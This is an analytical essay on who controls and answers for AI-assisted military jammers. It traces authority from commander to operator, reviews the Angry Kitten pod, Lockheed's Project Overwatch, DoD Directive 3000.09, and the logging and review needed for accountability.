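If a jammer on a raid might come across the radios of a civilian ambulance service, people in at least five jobs have a say in whether it may jam them. The table simplifies the arrangements in US doctrine and reprogramming practice. Real units divide the work differently, and one person may do two of the jobs.

| Person | What they can change | When | What they usually can't change or know |
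|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | The purpose of the jamming, the acceptable risk, and who may start or stop it | Days before, or by order during the mission | Which signals belong to the ambulances |
| Spectrum manager | Which frequencies are off limits, where and for how long | During planning, with later amendments | How the software will label a signal |
| Library programmer | How the equipment labels a known emitter, and the response stored for it | Hours to months before the flight | Where the aircraft will meet that emitter |
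| Mission planner | The files, weights, limits and modes for this flight | Usually just before take-off | Whether the labels in the files are right |
| Operator | The mode, a halt, and perhaps the goals | During the flight | What is in the library, and whether a label is true |

The commander might decide that nobody may jam ambulance radios unless the crew's lives are at stake. The spectrum manager needs the radios' frequencies to put them on the restricted list, and the programmer needs recordings of their signals to mark them as neutral. The planner then chooses whether to load the limit as a firm block or as a preference that other goals can outweigh. By the time the officer takes off, the commander's exception for the crew's lives may have become a rule that the software applies whenever it calculates that a missile is coming.

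Authority also decreases along this chain as information about the signal increases. The commander can change the most but decides before anyone has detected the signal, and the officer who is there when it appears can change the least.

The Army's old "negative control" permits jamming on every unlisted frequency. Under that rule, any of the first four could have protected the ambulances, but none of them had to approve the attack. The jammer may cut off the radios because several people, each for a different reason, did not forbid it. Under positive control, someone must clear the target, so an investigator has a particular decision to examine.

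Several people catch more mistakes than one if they look at different evidence. Suppose the library wrongly labels 1,000 civilian radios as hostile, and five people each have an even chance of noticing any one mistake. If they check independently, about 31 mistakes get past all of them (1,000 × 0.5⁵). If the programmer checks the recordings and the other four just read the programmer's label, about 500 do. These numbers are invented, but the dependence is realistic. A spectrum manager who compares the label with a list of civilian frequencies adds an independent check, while a planner who loads the file and an officer who reads the display do not.

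The four people on the ground have the least control when the emitter is new. If the ambulance service bought unfamiliar radios last month, they have decided only what the jammer does with signals it doesn't recognise. That decision can be a strong limit, such as a ban on jamming them over a city. But if they left the jammer free to attack, the software makes the first judgement about whose radio it is. DARPA wanted BLADE and ARC for emitters of this kind, so the argument that control lies with these people is strongest for familiar emitters, where cognitive jammers are least needed.

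### Angry Kitten and the programmers

The best public example of control by programmers is Angry Kitten, a jamming pod that began as a training aid. According to the Navy's account (DVIDS, 2026), the Air Force wanted pods that could imitate enemy jammers for its pilots to train against. Georgia Tech Research Institute developed the technology, and Navy engineers built it into a pod that first flew in 2017. An Air National Guard and Air Force Reserve test center in Tucson later borrowed some pods and found that they could also jam enemy radars. The center has since obtained permission to take them into a combat theatre.

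The pod combines dedicated hardware, for speed, with software that handles more complex decisions. Government programmers can rewrite its responses themselves. The Navy says that when an enemy changes radar tactics, its team can update the jammer in days instead of waiting months for a contract modification. This arrangement meets the test of intent fairly well, because people who want a different response can produce one. It also moves control from a contractor to people a commander can direct. However, the Navy's account is publicity for its own engineers and contains no figures for how often they made such changes or how well the new responses worked.

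Reprogramming in days is still too slow for a radar that changes its signal in seconds. In March 2025 Christopher Culver, the test center's technical lead for electronic warfare, said operators were reprogramming techniques and pushing real-time updates to the pod. "Operators" here seems to include people who write responses, so his statement reveals little about what a pilot can do. If it means someone on the ground can change a response while the aircraft is flying, the jobs of programmer, planner and operator start to merge. This would improve control, because a person who understands the response would be at work while the crew is using it, but anyone else would have less time to check the change. That may be acceptable on a test range, where a bad update mostly means a wasted flight.

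For Air Force aircraft, much of the programmer's work falls to the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing in Florida, which the Air Force activated in 2021. Koslov, the wing's commander when Demarest published *US Air Force electronic warfare commander seeks spectrum dominance* (2023), said that no commander had focused on the service's electronic warfare before 2021. The wing's analysts receive data on unfamiliar emissions from around the world and send updated mission data files back to aircraft, according to Breaking Defense's *Lockheed test-flies F-35 with artificial intelligence to quickly ID unknown contacts* (2026).

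This gives the wing an influence that no pilot has, because a correction or an error in one entry can affect every aircraft that loads the file. However, the wing does not decide whether a commander wants a particular radar jammed, and it does not write the entries from its own knowledge alone. Vedula and colleagues note that the process also relies on the National Air and Space Intelligence Center. They recommend that the Air Force make it possible to update mission data in the air, which they say would need important changes in policy. One of those changes would have to concern the officer, who might have rehearsed with one file and be flying with a different one by the middle of the mission.

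### The label on an F-35 pilot's display

Lockheed Martin (2026) announced on 23 February that in Project Overwatch, its test on an F-35, a machine learning model had resolved ambiguities among emitters during a flight at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada and shown its identification on the pilot's display. Engineers then used an automated tool to label new emitters, retrained the model within minutes to recognise them, and reloaded it for the next flight.

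The model therefore learned on the ground, between flights, when people could in principle examine the new version. Lockheed Martin did not describe any such check. *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses* (Trevithick, 2026) points out that the "minutes" exclude the time needed to take the data off the aircraft and load the update, which is unknown.

Lockheed Martin presented Overwatch as an aid to identification and reported no jamming. But if a jammer used labels made this way, whoever approved a new label after one flight would in effect decide which targets aircraft could attack on the next. An engineer who accepted the tool's suggested label too quickly could do more harm to an ambulance service than a careless pilot could, and might never learn of it.

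Trevithick recounts an earlier case in which this division of work succeeded. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, F-35s flying along NATO's eastern edge detected a Russian SA-20 air defence system that they couldn't identify. Colonel Craig Andrle, then head of the 388th Fighter Wing, said intelligence had placed an SA-20 there and that it was possibly operating in a wartime mode nobody had seen before. The aircraft flagged the signal, specialists updated the data and reloaded it, and NATO aircraft could then recognise the system. However, people could make this correction only between missions. Pilots had no way to enter the identification in flight, even if they knew what the system was.

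During the Overwatch flight, the pilot saw identifications from both the existing system and the new one, a company spokesperson told Trevithick. This is sensible because a disagreement gives the pilot a reason to doubt both. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, since the two systems probably use the same sensors. Lockheed Martin has not published how often they disagreed or which was right. The company also funded the project itself, a spokesperson confirmed to Breaking Defense, so the test doesn't show how the Air Force would divide authority between the pilot and the people who label emitters.

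### The Next Generation Jammer

The Next Generation Jammer is a set of pods for the Navy's EA-18G Growler. Shephard Media's *US Navy’s new jammer declared operational* (2025) reports that the Navy has declared the mid-band version ready for initial operations, following a carrier deployment in 2024. No known statement from the Navy or the Pentagon's test office supports the claim that the jammer acts without human permission.

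Several true statements could be mistaken for that claim. L3Harris (2026), which makes the low-band version, advertises software that the Navy can update rapidly, but people make those updates. Janes reports that an upgrade will improve the Growler's ability to "autonomously process and respond". That upgrade is to the aircraft, not the pod, and the aircraft may need an officer to switch on the mode that allows it to respond autonomously.

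The wording closest to the claim is about a different system. DefenseMirror's *L3Harris, Shield AI Demo Autonomous Electronic Warfare Capability* (2026) reported in March that the two companies had shown unmanned systems responding to electromagnetic threats "without human intervention". Flight tests with real emitters were still to come. L3Harris also makes a Next Generation Jammer pod, so readers could easily confuse the two systems.

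Even a confirmed report that a jammer acts without permission could be ambiguous. An officer who authorises a jammer to attack any radar that aims at the aircraft gives permission once, for perhaps thousands of transmissions. A journalist could then fairly write that the jammer acts without permission for each transmission, even though the Navy could fairly reply that a person had authorised them all.

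### What Squad X found about planning

If people control a jammer mainly through decisions they make beforehand, better planning should give them more control. DARPA's Squad X program, conceived in 2016 to help small units on foot, produced some evidence for this. In AFCEA's *AI and Attack Radios Teach DARPA Unexpected Lessons*, program manager Philip Root said his team had expected troops with artificial intelligence to decide faster than their opponents. Instead, those troops planned in depth, with several decision points and courses of action, while their opponents decided quickly because they were always reacting.

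Root gave no figures, and he credited the troops' better picture of the situation, which might have helped them whatever software they had. But his finding counts against the idea that the fastest decision-maker is in control. Planners could also give a jammer a decision point, such as an instruction to stop and ask the officer if unfamiliar radios appear near a town.

Squad X also produced BEAM, a family of radios made by CACI that troops used in Afghanistan and Iraq to find and attack enemy signals. According to Root, Marines and Special Forces units "would give the BEAM system the mission", and it changed its behaviour with the threat and the stage of the operation. This is unusually close to supervision by intent for a fielded jammer. BEAM used no machine learning, so people can evidently direct a jammer by mission without letting it reprogram itself. Root did not describe how the units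 entered the mission or what happened when BEAM misread a signal.

His team had battalions rehearse a mission in simulation before passing orders to squads, which then rehearsed their own parts. He also suggested certifying a unit and its artificial intelligence together. For a jammer, that would mean testing the commander, spectrum manager, programmer, planner and officer together on the ambulance case, which might reveal that each had assumed someone else had checked the frequencies.

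### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Under the directive, an operator who names a general class of target has not selected a target. A jammer with permission to attack "any radar that aims at us" would therefore appear to count as autonomous, if it counts as a weapon system.

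Under the Department of Defense's 2023 policy, many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are exempt, an exemption that would cover most jamming of radars and radios. The 2012 version gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example of such force. The 2023 version omits the example but keeps the exemption.

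The exemption is from senior review only. The other duties in the directive still apply:

- Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
- The weapon must keep to the time, place and other limits that they intend, or else stop or ask for more input.
- Its display must be understandable to trained operators, give feedback on the system's status, and offer clear ways to switch functions on and off.
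- Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.
- Officials should record why the weapon is exempt, before development and before fielding.

The exemption covers force used in accordance with another directive, 3000.03E, on non-lethal weapons. But according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Policy on Non-Lethal Weapons, and Other New Directives*, the 2013 text of that directive did not apply to electronic warfare. The department has since amended it. Officials probably meant to exempt some jammers, given the example in the 2012 version of the exemption, but the cross-reference may have subjected them to few additional rules.

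The policy may soon change, because in June 2026 the White House ordered an updated directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*. The 2023 version still appears to be the latest public text. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that people disagree on what "autonomous weapons" means, so a new definition could move jammers into or out of the policy.

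### When everyone has done their duty

Suppose that on Monday the commander orders the force to spare ambulances, and the spectrum manager restricts the frequencies in the ambulance service's latest notice. The programmer has already built an accurate library entry for an enemy radio, and the planner loads the current files. On Tuesday the ambulance service changes to new radios that happen to resemble the enemy radio. On Thursday the officer sees "hostile radio" on the display, has no reason to doubt it, and lets the jamming continue. An ambulance crew can't contact the hospital, and a patient dies.

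The officer is the easiest person to blame because the officer was closest to the event. But a careful officer would have done the same with that display, and punishing this one would not help the next officer. The other four can defend their own parts in the same way.

Blame requires that someone did wrong, whereas answering for an event means explaining it, making amends where possible, and changing whatever allowed it. The commander can owe all of that without having been careless, much as a company may have to compensate a customer for a defect its engineers could not have found. This fits the Army's rule that commanders may delegate authority but not responsibility.

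The commander has real control if he could have required the jammer to stay silent near the town, insisted on approving each radio target, or asked who checks for new civilian equipment. He then answers for choices that were open to him. If the service had supplied a jammer with none of those options, the officials who bought and approved it would have more to answer for than he would. Some commanders do have only nominal control, because they sign for every result whatever they could have known or changed, like the officer who approves every request.

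If everyone did their duty, someone may have divided the duties badly. In the example, nobody was assigned to ask the ambulance service whether its equipment had changed, or to compare civilian radios with the enemy entries in the library. That gap would remain even if all five people followed their instructions perfectly. An investigation that examines them one at a time will clear them all and miss the fault, which lies with whoever designed the arrangement and could have foreseen the gap.

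Tracing requires at least one person who both understands the system and accepts that others may hold them to account for its effects. Dividing the work can leave no one who understands the whole risk. For example, the programmer may know that the software confuses similar radios, while only the commander knows how much depends on the ambulances in a particular town. One remedy is for the programmer to tell the commander in plain terms how often the jammer makes this mistake, such as for one civilian radio in 50, and for the commander to accept or refuse that risk.

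There will still be cases where nobody did wrong or designed the system badly. If the service had switched radios ten minutes before the raid, the death might be an accident. Older weapons cause such accidents too, and such accidents do not by themselves show that control was missing.

### Logs, named authorities and review

An investigator can make these distinctions only if the jammer's log contains more than the software's own conclusions. A jammer that attacked the wrong radio may still have logged that it stayed within every limit.

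| What an investigator needs to find out | The record that would help |
|---|---|
| What the jammer transmitted | Measurements of the signal leaving the antenna |
| Why it classed the radio as hostile | The received signal, the label and the software's stated confidence |
| Which software was running | The version of the model and library, with anything learned since |
| What people had told it to do | Every goal, limit and mode, with who set it and when |
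| What the officer could have known | The display as it looked at the time |
| Whom the jamming harmed | Reports from people outside the unit |

A jammer that learns in flight has to save its model as it stood at each decision. Otherwise engineers can't rerun the decision, because the software that made it no longer exists. The Pentagon now requires a related kind of record from its developers. Under rules that took effect in September 2026, teams that use artificial intelligence (AI) to write software must record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The developers remain fully accountable for the code, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. These rules concern how people write software, and may not cover a jammer that changes its own model in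 flight.

Recording who authorized an attack matters as much as recording the data. If a log gives "mission file" as the authority, nobody in particular has to explain the attack. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that each hurdle in the approval process for counter-drone weapons have a responsible owner and a deadline, and that anyone who rejects a request sign an explanation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he later issued a corrected copy. The order is meant to get weapons to troops faster, and ExecutiveGov's summary doesn't mention a signed explanation for approvals. A rule like that makes refusing harder than agreeing. For jamming near a town, a commander might instead want a signed reason from whoever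 permits it.

The memo also supports Project Spectrum Strike, software that automates the coordination and approval of federal spectrum use. If the military extended such software to jamming, it would take over part of the spectrum manager's job. Those who argue that control is spread over many people could then no longer count the spectrum manager among them.

The June memorandum does not establish who is accountable for a wrong transmission. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promises "clear lines of accountability" under the chain of command. Small Wars Journal's (2026) summary says commanders at every level are personally accountable, but for obligations concerning censorship, ideological bias and unauthorised surveillance.

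Someone also has to read the logs. Nobody could examine all 360,000 choices that the invented jammer makes in an hour, so reviewers would have to concentrate on a few kinds of event, such as attacks on unfamiliar emitters and cases in which an outside report contradicts the log. They also need the power to correct a library entry, remove a learned response or restrict a mode before the next flight. Such a review can't help the patient in the example, but it can keep the same mistake from recurring.

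*The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) lists oversight throughout a system's life as one way to reduce the risks of military artificial intelligence. It is uncertain whether the Pentagon will provide it. For a report published in October 2026, the Government Accountability Office surveyed ten officials, each working on a different military project that uses artificial intelligence, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The ten projects were a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage. The Pentagon division that helps teach the guidelines on responsible artificial intelligence had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

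Records can also misrepresent who was responsible if they cover only part of the chain of decisions. Equipment in the aircraft can easily log every button the officer presses, while the planner's reasons for choosing a weight may exist only in someone's memory. After a wrong transmission, such a log would make the officer look like the only person who had made a decision.
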